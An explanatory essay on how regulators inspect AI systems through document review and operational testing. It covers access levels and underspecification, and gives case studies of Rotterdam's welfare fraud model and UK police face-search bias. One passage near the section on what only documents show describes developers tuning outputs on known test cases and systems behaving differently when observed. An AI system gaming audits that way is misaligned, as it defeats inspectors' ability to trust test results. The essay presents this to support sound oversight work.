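# Powers to inspect AI systems: reviewing the documents or testing the running system

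## What inspectors can ask for, and what the papers leave out

Public authorities inspect AI systems to find out whether the systems and the companies behind them comply with the law. In a document review, an inspector reads what the company supplies, such as technical files, policies and reports of the company's own tests. An inspector can also carry out an operational test, which means running the system on chosen inputs, or having the company run it, and recording what it does. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives a simple example of an operational test. A company claims that its image classifier copes with a certain amount of visual noise, so the auditor adds that noise to a set of test images and measures whether the classifier still reaches the required accuracy.

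A programmer writes the rules of ordinary software, so someone who reads the code carefully can often work out what it will do in a given case. This is harder with learned systems, because their behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers (sometimes billions of them) that a training process has fitted to data. The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market is the provider. An organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank, is the deployer.

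### Where the debate began

In August 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, and Reset, an organisation concerned with how digital information markets are run, brought together regulators, academics and people from industry in an early attempt to list what an inspector of algorithms would need. They took COVID-19 misinformation as their test case. Social media companies had announced measures against it, but outsiders had few ways to check the results. The campaign group Avaaz found that 41% of the misinformation it analysed on Facebook had stayed up without a warning label, although Facebook's own fact-checking partners had debunked 65%. *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (2020), the Institute's briefing from the meeting, called for compulsory powers to obtain evidence on a company's policies, the processes that put them into effect, and the outcomes.

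A follow-up, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), surveyed six methods for examining outcomes. They range from reading the code to using "sock puppets", programs that pose as users and record what a platform shows them. It also warned that a technical audit alone would not be a sufficient inspection, and that regulators would need explicit legal powers to use these methods.

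Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper rather than a statement of policy, sorted inspections into governance audits of policies and paperwork, empirical audits of inputs and outputs, and technical audits of data, code and methods. At the time, the competition authority could already request data and code from businesses, and the data protection regulator could carry out tests on a company's premises. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can now order tests and watch them, but the online safety law that gave it this power had not yet passed.

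In the United States, legal scholars made the argument in work on monitoring powers, which let an agency look into a business before anyone has opened an investigation. In *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) drew on the law professor Rory Van Loo's 2019 work on the monitoring authority that American agencies already hold, and argued that this authority fits digital systems badly. Their proposals go further than the British ones. An agency could probe any system with test inputs, and companies could not evade or corrupt the probing. The agency could also order a company to produce evidence that does not yet exist, for example by showing two versions of a screen to different users to test whether one of them manipulates people. For systems where mistakes would do the most harm, such as voting machines or power grids, an agency could demand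 "full reproducibility", meaning a copy of the data, code and operating environment good enough to repeat the training or to reproduce the exact outputs. Cohen and colleagues concede that this would be very expensive and would rule out some engineering techniques.

### The evidence and the questions it answers

These proposals cover much the same list of materials, and each item on it suits a different question.

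| Evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and process records | What did the company intend, and who was responsible? | Whether practice follows the policy |
| Technical file | What is the system for, how did the provider build it, and how well did it score? | Behaviour that the provider did not measure |
| Interviews | Why did staff choose this design, and what did they know? | Whatever staff do not know or will not tell |
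| Training and test data | Whom and what do the data represent, and where do they come from? | What the model made of the data |
| Code | What does the software optimise for, and how do its parts connect? | The effects on users |
| Logs (a system's own records of past inputs, outputs and events) | What did the system do in real cases? | Responses to inputs that never occurred |
| Operational test | What does the system do with this input? | Why it does so, and what it does with inputs nobody tried |

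The DRCF gives the example of a platform that uses an algorithm to moderate hate speech. An inspector reading the policy can see whether the company's definition of hate speech matches the legal one, and whether a person reviews the posts that the algorithm flags. To learn whether the algorithm catches hate speech, the inspector has to run an empirical audit, which means creating simulated users, feeding in harmful, harmless and ambiguous posts, and checking what happens to those posts. If the algorithm misses too much, a technical audit of the training data and the objective that the developers set may explain why. The regulators suggest that the empirical audit could come first, because it can find a problem without explaining it. The EU's AI Act requires inspectors to review documents before testing the system.

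### Black-box and white-box access

An operational test reveals more when the tester has deeper access to the system. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like anyone who types a question into ChatGPT. A tester with white-box access can also examine the parameters, the code and the system's internal state while it runs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

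*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) details the practical uses of white-box access, which lets a tester see inside the model. A tester with only inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. One with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and use that to find failures. The tester can also study the model separately from the filters around it, or fine-tune it, which means giving it a short burst of further training that can bring out abilities its normal behaviour hides. The paper puts documents, source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, since someone can have all the parameters without knowing how the company arrived at them.

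"Grey-box access", the level between black-box and white-box access, has no settled meaning. Casper and colleagues and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) use it to mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to what a deployer typically holds: logs, the standing instructions given to the model, and traces of the software tools it called, but not the model's parameters. A statute that granted "grey-box access" without defining it would invite a dispute about which meaning applied.

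Outside regulators usually start with the least access. *AI Forensics* describes them as the typical black-box investigators, who arrive after the fact and need the company's cooperation for anything deeper. The public version of a product is also hard to test. *Expanding External Access*, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, points out that safety filters can hide what a model can do and that query caps may leave too few results for a statistical conclusion. A power to have the filters switched off and the caps lifted would solve both problems. Even then, no one group would see everything. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often observe behaviour that controlled testing never brings out.

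Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and that access to the entire development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access alone is too weak for rigorous work. Both would require more than documents, and their positions are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues also quote Google telling the EU in 2021 that input/output auditing was a better check than access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated, but it suggests that a company may find a test easier to accept than a demand for its code.

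### Why a description does not settle behaviour

Inspectors cannot determine what a system will do from the provider's technical file, even if the file gives a complete and honest account of the training data, the type of model, the training method and the test results. There are several reasons for this, and they build on one another.

Inspectors cannot read the parameters as rules. A large neural network computes an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and no single number in the chain corresponds to "refuse applicants without a fixed address". A printout of the parameters would therefore give inspectors nothing to check against the law. Interpretability tools, which try to identify what parts of a network respond to, help somewhat, but they need white-box access and a running model.

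An inspector might hope to reason from the recipe instead. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed why this fails. Training searches a set F of possible models for one, f, with a low expected error:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is the correct answer, and both come from the same source as the training data. The developers then check the chosen model on held-out data, which are examples from that source that they kept out of training. D'Amour and colleagues call the process underspecified when many models in F would pass this check about equally well. The developers cannot use the check to choose among these models, which form the set F\*, so the one the company sells is a matter of chance.

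Very small accidents of training can change how a model behaves. The researchers, most of them at Google, used production-quality training processes to retrain models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from patient records. They varied arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random choices. The retrained models scored about the same on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. The researchers found evidence of this in every application they tried. A mismatch between training data and real use would have been enough to explain all the models getting worse by the same amount, but the divergence meant that the training process had not fully determined their behaviour. Cen and Alur consider the training data, the training procedure and the model's architecture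 separately, and conclude that an inspector with any one of them can spot obvious flaws but cannot say how the finished system behaves. Of the forms of access they consider, only access to the trained model itself avoids this problem.

Performance also depends on where the system is used. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Such models are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's documentation gave the first version an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC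 of 0.65, with single hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model was a logistic regression, a formula with one weight for each input, which is about as easy to read as learned systems get, but being able to read it did not help anyone predict how well it would perform in a new hospital.

Some of the gap had causes other than the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it partly followed doctors who already suspected an infection, and that Epic had measured it against a non-clinical definition of sepsis. They tested the second version, which Epic tunes to each site, on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time broadly matching or exceeding the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic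 had reported. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare one of 37. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, against 25% at Emory. A file that gave a single recommended threshold would therefore not show how the model performs at each hospital.

Documents also go out of date. The DRCF notes that developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, that earlier performance figures may no longer hold after retraining, and that models which keep learning on users' own devices diverge. An inspector needs to know about the deployed version, meaning the exact software, parameters and settings that people face today, but the file may describe an earlier version.

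Finally, the provider decides what to measure and what to report. The main weakness of self-reported figures, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2020 briefing, is that nobody independent has verified them and the company picks which ones to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable models, finds that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The omissions need not be deliberate. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, so a file may be thin only because the team was short of time.

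### Two models with the same score

An accurate figure can leave out a lot. For example, two models might each get 5% of cases wrong on the same test set of 10,000, where a subgroup, such as people with a rare type of employment contract, makes up 4% of the test set.

| | Cases | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 400 | 20 (5%) | 240 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 480 (5%) | 260 (2.7%) |
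| Whole test set | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |

The technical file for either model can accurately list an error rate of 5%. If s is the error rate in the subgroup and r the rate among everyone else, that figure fixes only the weighted sum 0.04s + 0.96r = 0.05. Model B satisfies it with s = 0.60 and r = 0.027. A model that got every member of the subgroup wrong would also satisfy it if it erred on about 1% of everyone else. For a group this small, an overall rate of 5% is consistent with any subgroup error rate from 0 to 100%.

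An inspector who can run the models can tell them apart with fifty cases from the subgroup. Model A would get two or three wrong, and model B about thirty. Fifty cases drawn at random would be nearly useless, since on average only two would come from the subgroup. The gap between the models' overall error rates also grows if the deployer serves a public with more people from the subgroup. In a district where they are 20% of the population, model A still errs 5% of the time and model B about 14%.

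The file would have shown the 60% if the provider had broken the results down by type of contract. But the provider would have had to think of the group, record who belonged to it, and choose to report the result. An inspector with the power to test the system can choose which group to examine.

Comparing subgroups in this way is one of the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe. Another uses test data collected under different conditions from the training data, such as images from a different scanner. A contrastive test changes one detail of a single input, such as a job applicant's sex, and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

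### What logs can and cannot add

Logs avoid some of these objections because they record real use instead of tests the provider chose. Inspectors can use them to investigate a complaint about a decision, or to check whether staff ever overrule the machine's recommendation. Tests on new inputs can't do either. According to *AI Forensics*, the deployer also holds records of the instructions that were in force and the actions an AI agent took, which an incident investigator will want first. All of this depends on someone having switched logging on, and Verma and colleagues list poor logging among the common obstacles to audits.

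More fundamentally, a log contains only what has happened. If model B were used for its first year in a town with hardly anyone from the subgroup, its logs would look excellent, but they could not show what it would do in another town or how it would have treated the same applicant with one fact changed. Logs often do not even show which outputs were wrong. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

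New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, auditors must use historical data and may use test data only where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The rules also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, so the corresponding analysis excludes applicants who did not state it. Even a long record of past use may therefore contain too few usable cases.

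Logs also exist only once the system is in use. A trained model is a fixed mathematical object, so it can be put through a controlled trial before deployment, which is impossible with a loan officer's future judgement. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) argue in *Regulating Algorithms* that regulators should therefore examine models after training and before deployment. Such an examination also separates what the lender controls from bad luck, since a sound lending model can produce many defaults in a recession. They caution that testing every model may cost more than a regulator can afford. Testing only where bad outcomes have appeared is cheaper, but by then people have already been harmed.

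### What only the documents show

Tests also miss things that documents can show, such as what the company meant the system to do, where the data came from, which risks its staff already knew about, and who approved the release. Much of American law depends on intent, as Cen and Alur point out, and memos and meeting notes can provide evidence of it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that agencies collect internal messages, staff training materials, the measures a company uses to judge its employees' work, and records of the models it trained and then rejected.

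For example, around 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts in its news feed. In 2019 its own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic or low-quality material. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An outside tester might have noticed that the feed favoured emotional posts, but only the company's files recorded the exact weight and the fact that staff had seen its consequences. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier look at the training objective might have made the company justify the choice or drop it.

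Documents also help an inspector decide what to test. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. An inspector who knew how the hospital had collected the photographs would think to test the same lesion with and without ink, but one who had only the finished model might not. Records of the training data also help an inspector interpret a high score, which may reflect memorization if the test questions were already in that data.

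Test results are only as reliable as the match between the system tested and the one in use, and a company can manipulate what inspectors see. Cohen and colleagues recall that Uber used analytics to recognise and refuse ride requests from city transport officials. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. Cen and Alur are therefore too confident when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice because software, unlike a hiring manager, has no reason to act differently when observed. To rule out such manipulation, an inspector needs the company's release records and logs to establish which version was tested and which the public was using.

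## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and UK police face search

Rotterdam's welfare office and Britain's police forces both used machine-learning systems for years, with documentation on file. The public learned how unevenly the systems treated different groups only after testers ran them on chosen inputs and counted the results. No regulator ordered either test. Journalists tested the Rotterdam model after the city agreed to hand it over, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test of the police software.

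### Scoring 30,000 welfare recipients

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to pick out welfare recipients who might be breaking the benefit rules. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a score between 0 and 1, and each year officials investigated about a thousand of those with the highest scores. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. People could lose part or all of their benefit over small errors.

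*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, children, money problems and command of Dutch. Some were caseworkers' judgements, such as comments on a person's appearance. The city had trained the model on records of people it had already investigated, each labelled with whether investigators had found fraud.

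The model is a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts a person by asking up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and ends in a number. Training adds the trees one after another, so that each new tree corrects some of the errors that remain. The score for a person x is

score(x) = g(t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t₅₀₀(x))

where tᵢ(x) is the number from tree i, and g rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. Anyone can follow a single tree with a pencil. Working out from all 500 what difference a person's age makes is another matter, because the effect of one attribute depends on the rest. Being a woman, for instance, added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without.

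The training data was not representative of welfare recipients. The city had chosen some people at random, but it had investigated others because of an anonymous tip or because they belonged to a group it was targeting, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random. Only 52 were under 27, where a representative sample would have included about 880, yet age influenced the score more than any other input.

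### The audit of 2021

The city wrote a 64-page draft report on the welfare model project, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018). In April 2021 its audit office published a review of how Rotterdam organised and recorded its use of algorithms, with the welfare model as an example.

According to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), the city had no complete list of its algorithms, nobody with final responsibility for them and no guidelines for evaluating them. The city also did not check whether an algorithm worked better than older methods. For the welfare model, the auditors could not trace how staff had settled the ethical questions, and recipients could not see what part the algorithm had played in their being called in. The auditors also warned that the model might produce biased outcomes, for instance by using low literacy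 as a proxy, an input that carries information about some other characteristic. They judged the city's precautions inadequate. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

In a letter to the city council, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) called for a stop to risk profiling until it was clear whether, and how, the city could do it lawfully. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government reported Rotterdam's statement that its developers looked critically at whether the model's inputs were discriminatory. The government added that, according to the audit, the city needed to record these checks better.

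Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. WIRED links the pause to the audit, while the city told Braun and colleagues that it had suspended the model because its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove. Both explanations may be true. Either way, the audit was a considerable success for document review. It published no measured difference between groups, yet the city stopped using the system shortly afterwards, nearly two years before outsiders had any test results.

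### Getting hold of the model

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, had meanwhile been sending freedom-of-information requests about such systems to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released its training code, a list of inputs and their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* dates from this stage, when the journalists had the source code but could not yet run the trained model. The city handed over the model file in autumn 2022, after almost two years of requests and negotiation. None of the dozens of other cities the journalists contacted handed over theirs.

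The city refused to release the training data, on privacy grounds. It sent a web page of charts showing how each input was distributed, and the journalists found real records, without names or postcodes, in the page's code. The city confirmed that this was a mistake. The reporter Todd Feathers observes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) that most municipalities are much less forthcoming. The best-known test of a European welfare algorithm thus depended on a city's goodwill and an employee's mistake, neither of which an inspector with a legal power to run the model would have needed.

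### Changing one attribute at a time

The journalists, working with WIRED, had the model and the data on their own computers, which gave them full white-box access. For their main tests, they only needed to put records in and read scores out. Like the city, they treated the top 10% of scores as high risk, and they compared groups in two ways.

The simpler comparison uses the records as they are. It asks whether women, say, are flagged as often as men:

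P(d = 1 | G = woman) = P(d = 1 | G = man)

Here d = 1 means a person's score is in the high-risk range, and G is the person's gender. If the two sides differ, gender itself may not be the reason. For example, the women in the data might be younger on average, and the model gives younger people higher scores.

To separate the two explanations, the journalists ran a contrastive test on the entire dataset. They made two copies of it, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left the other attributes alone, and scored both. This tests a stricter condition:

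P(d = 1 | G = woman, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = man, C = c)

where C stands for everything else the model uses. Any difference between a person's two scores must now come from the gender input, since nothing else has changed. For attributes with many values, such as the number of days at an address, they made a copy for each of several chosen values.

Changing one input without changing others linked to it can produce an impossible record, such as a childless person with three children, and the score for that record would be meaningless. The journalists found more than 130 of these links in the city's code and data, and they changed linked inputs together. The copies still included some unlikely people, such as people over 60 with young children.

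The two comparisons can give quite different results. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from attributes that tend to go with having children. For gender, the difference grew instead. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real records but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, because other attributes in the real records partly offset the effect of gender. An inspector needs both comparisons, because a model with no gender input would pass a test that changes only gender, even if the model penalised women through their work history.

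Of the attributes related to ethnicity, command of Dutch made the biggest difference. About 20 inputs measured some aspect of language. When the journalists set all the relevant ones to poor Dutch, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as when they set them all to good Dutch. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. The journalists also changed several attributes together to create typical recipients. By definition, 10% of the original records were in the high-risk range. When the journalists changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% were in that range, over five times the figure for single Dutch men.

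| Subject | Audit office's conclusions, 2021 | Test of the model, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Low literacy as a proxy could lead to bias | Poor Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
| Gender | No figure | Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged |
| Combined attributes | No figure | Migrant mothers were over five times as likely to be flagged as single Dutch men |
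| Responsibility | Badly organised | Not something a test can measure |
| Ethical choices | Impossible to trace | Not something a test can measure |
| Openness to recipients | People could not see the algorithm's part in their case | Not something a test can measure |

The auditors' suspicion about language was correct, and the journalists quantified it. For most other subjects in the table, only one of the two inquiries provided any information.

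The journalists never received the labels that recorded who had committed fraud, so they could measure how often the model flagged each group but not how often it was wrong about each group. This matters because young people, for example, might break the rules more often, and a model built to find rule-breakers would then be expected to flag more of them. Even with the labels, the error rates would be doubtful where past investigators had concentrated on certain groups. The journalists also had to run their tests on the training data, which was unrepresentative. They repeated the tests on artificial records with similar patterns and got mostly similar results, although men were now slightly more likely than women to be flagged in the simple comparison. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, so the figures describe the version used in 2020 and 2021. About 70% of the inputs were the same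 as in the 2017–2018 version.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, said its own tests had produced similar results, and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. The council adopted rules for the city's algorithms in 2022, and Gemeente Rotterdam has since proposed a revision to take account of the audit and the EU's AI Act. The audit office's second review, *Kleur bekennen*, was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. Rotterdam was not the only public body with such a gap, as France's social security agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias.

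### Searching 19 million custody photographs

British police use face search on a far larger scale. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or doorbell, can compare it with about 19 million photographs taken in custody and held in the Police National Database. The police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live systems that scan passers-by. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces make about 25,000 such searches a month. The database has had face search since 2013 and has used its current software, from the company Cognitec, since an upgrade in 2021.

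The written assurances mostly concerned the people using the software. Results were to be treated as intelligence, not evidence. A trained user and then an investigating officer had to look at every possible match, and officers had to find other support for a match before acting on it. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, had tested different software, an algorithm from NEC, for two police forces. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* summarised the results for retrospective search as showing no variation between demographic groups. Someone looking for evidence on "police facial recognition" could easily have assumed that this covered the national database.

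Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found that the upgraded Cognitec software returned seven times as many correct matches as the old version. But the tests also found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups.

### How a match threshold works

The software compares the picture of the suspect, called the probe, with each photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns a list of the best matches. To keep poor matches off the list, the police can set a threshold T so that the software returns only photographs that score above it.

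A search can go wrong in two ways. The suspect may be in the database and not appear on the list, which is a missed match. Or the suspect may not be in the database at all, and the software may return somebody else, which is a false match. NPL measures the two with separate kinds of search:

true positive rate = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database

false positive rate = searches that return anyone above T ÷ searches for people who are not in the database

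Raising T can only shorten the list. It removes false matches, but also some correct ones that scored low, perhaps because of bad light or an odd angle. No setting is best for every purpose. A police force looking for a murderer may prefer a long list even if many of the names are wrong, while the people wrongly listed would prefer a short one.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned a test of the Cognitec software in winter 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's full report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), is dated October 2025, and the government published it that December.

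The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and some were police cadets under 18. Photographers had taken custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and ordinary camera shots of them, and nearly all the volunteers had taken selfies. The laboratory added the volunteers' portraits to about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). It ran 3,513 searches for people in this database and 3,914 for people it had left out.

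With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and its results were close to perfect for every group. But without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database always returns a list of strangers, so the laboratory repeated the analysis at five threshold settings. The table gives the false positive rate for each group and, in the last row, how often the software found a person who was in the database.

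| | T = 0.70 | T = 0.75 | T = 0.80 | T = 0.85 | T = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **All, false positives** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
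| **All, right person found** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people in the database and another 1,000 for people who are not. At a threshold of 0.80, they would miss 10 people and get false matches in 27 searches. At 0.90, they would get no false matches but miss 81 people. At 0.70, they would miss only 2 people but get false matches in 326 searches.

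The same threshold has such different effects because the software tends to give higher similarity scores to two different Black women than to two different White men. More pairs of different Black women therefore score above the threshold. The false positive rate also varied by age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

At a threshold of 0.90, the gap in false matches had closed, but the software found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the White people and 86.9% of the Black people. These differences were also statistically significant. They matter less to innocent people, because failing to find a suspect doesn't put anyone else under suspicion, but they matter to the victims of crimes that go unsolved.

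### What the average conceals

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but the rate was 9.9% for Black women and rounded to zero for White men. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, and, as in the earlier example of two models with the same score, it also depends on the mix of people, here those whose pictures the police search for.

NPL gives arrest numbers by ethnicity and gender, which can approximate the mix of suspects in real searches. About 69% of those arrested were White men and 1% were Black women. Weighting the group rates in the table by those numbers lowers the overall false positive rate at 0.80 from 2.7% to about 0.6%. A force could truthfully report the lower figure even though the rate for Black women is still 9.9%.

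A false match puts people already in the database at risk, because someone whose photograph is wrongly returned may become a suspect. They usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. NPL calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70 and with a mix of probes matching the arrest numbers, Asian men would make up 27% of the people wrongly returned as the best match, although they are about 7% of those arrested. White men would make up 29%. NPL also notes that the mix of probes can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

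Most of the test's limits suggest that errors are more common in real searches. The volunteers' pictures were generally sharp and well posed, while stills from security cameras may not be. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one, so it contains many more people who happen to look like the suspect. At the same threshold, a search of it should return strangers more often, although NPL did not measure by how much. However, NPL tested only the software, not the officers who check its suggestions. The 9.9% figure for Black women comes from pictures of 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the likely range is roughly 5% to 15%, and even the low end is far above the rate for White women.

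### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs received NPL's findings in September 2024, long before the public learned of the problem, according to Wilding and Boffey, who worked from internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

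That is a drop of three quarters, but it does not show how many good leads the police lost, because a "possible match" may be the right person or a stranger. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. Real pictures are worse and correct matches from them probably score lower, so the true loss was likely greater. To settle the dispute, the police would have had to sample past searches and count how many of the lost matches were correct.

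The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's summary states that, at the setting police use, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, that rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. If the Home Office took its figure from those results, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The summary omits that rate and mentions only that the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". By then, others had begun to repeat the 99% figure without the false positive rate. Policing Insight, for example, reported that the system returns the correct identity in 99% of cases.

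### Responses up to late 2026

The Home Office replied that officers check every result, that the police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm which can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to try out the new algorithm in 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to look into how forces were using face search.

It is uncertain how much protection the officers' checks offer. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people comparing pairs of faces made errors in up to 32.5% and 34% of cases. Trained police staff may do better, but when the software works well, the strangers it returns are people a human checker would find hard to rule out. The chiefs' council's documents record no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false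 match.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, did not learn of the findings until late November 2025, over a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity. In March 2026 the ICO was still discussing the matter with the Home Office. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias, whether from the technology, the training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. The regulator was already auditing individual forces by then and made 107 recommendations across the five it audited, according to Local Government Lawyer's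 *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. Compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced new legislation, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and future technologies. A week later the police inspectorate, which had earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective search (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*), reported that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and that some did not look for enough other evidence before acting on one. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors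 Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that the inspectors still found bias in the algorithm and that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The guidance already included the human safeguards, but some staff were not following them.

### Would better documents have been enough?

Outsiders might not have needed to run either system if Rotterdam had kept a proper file and the Home Office had shared its own. How far that is true depends on which findings each file could have contained.

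Rotterdam's file listed the model's inputs, ranked them by influence with age at the top, and recorded that the model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The Dutch national audit office had needed only the list of inputs to identify fluency in Dutch as a possible source of discrimination. A reader could have correctly concluded from these documents that the model was weak and probably unfair to migrants. But reading them could not have revealed the factor of 2.2 for poor Dutch, or that parenthood itself explained little of the extra suspicion of parents.

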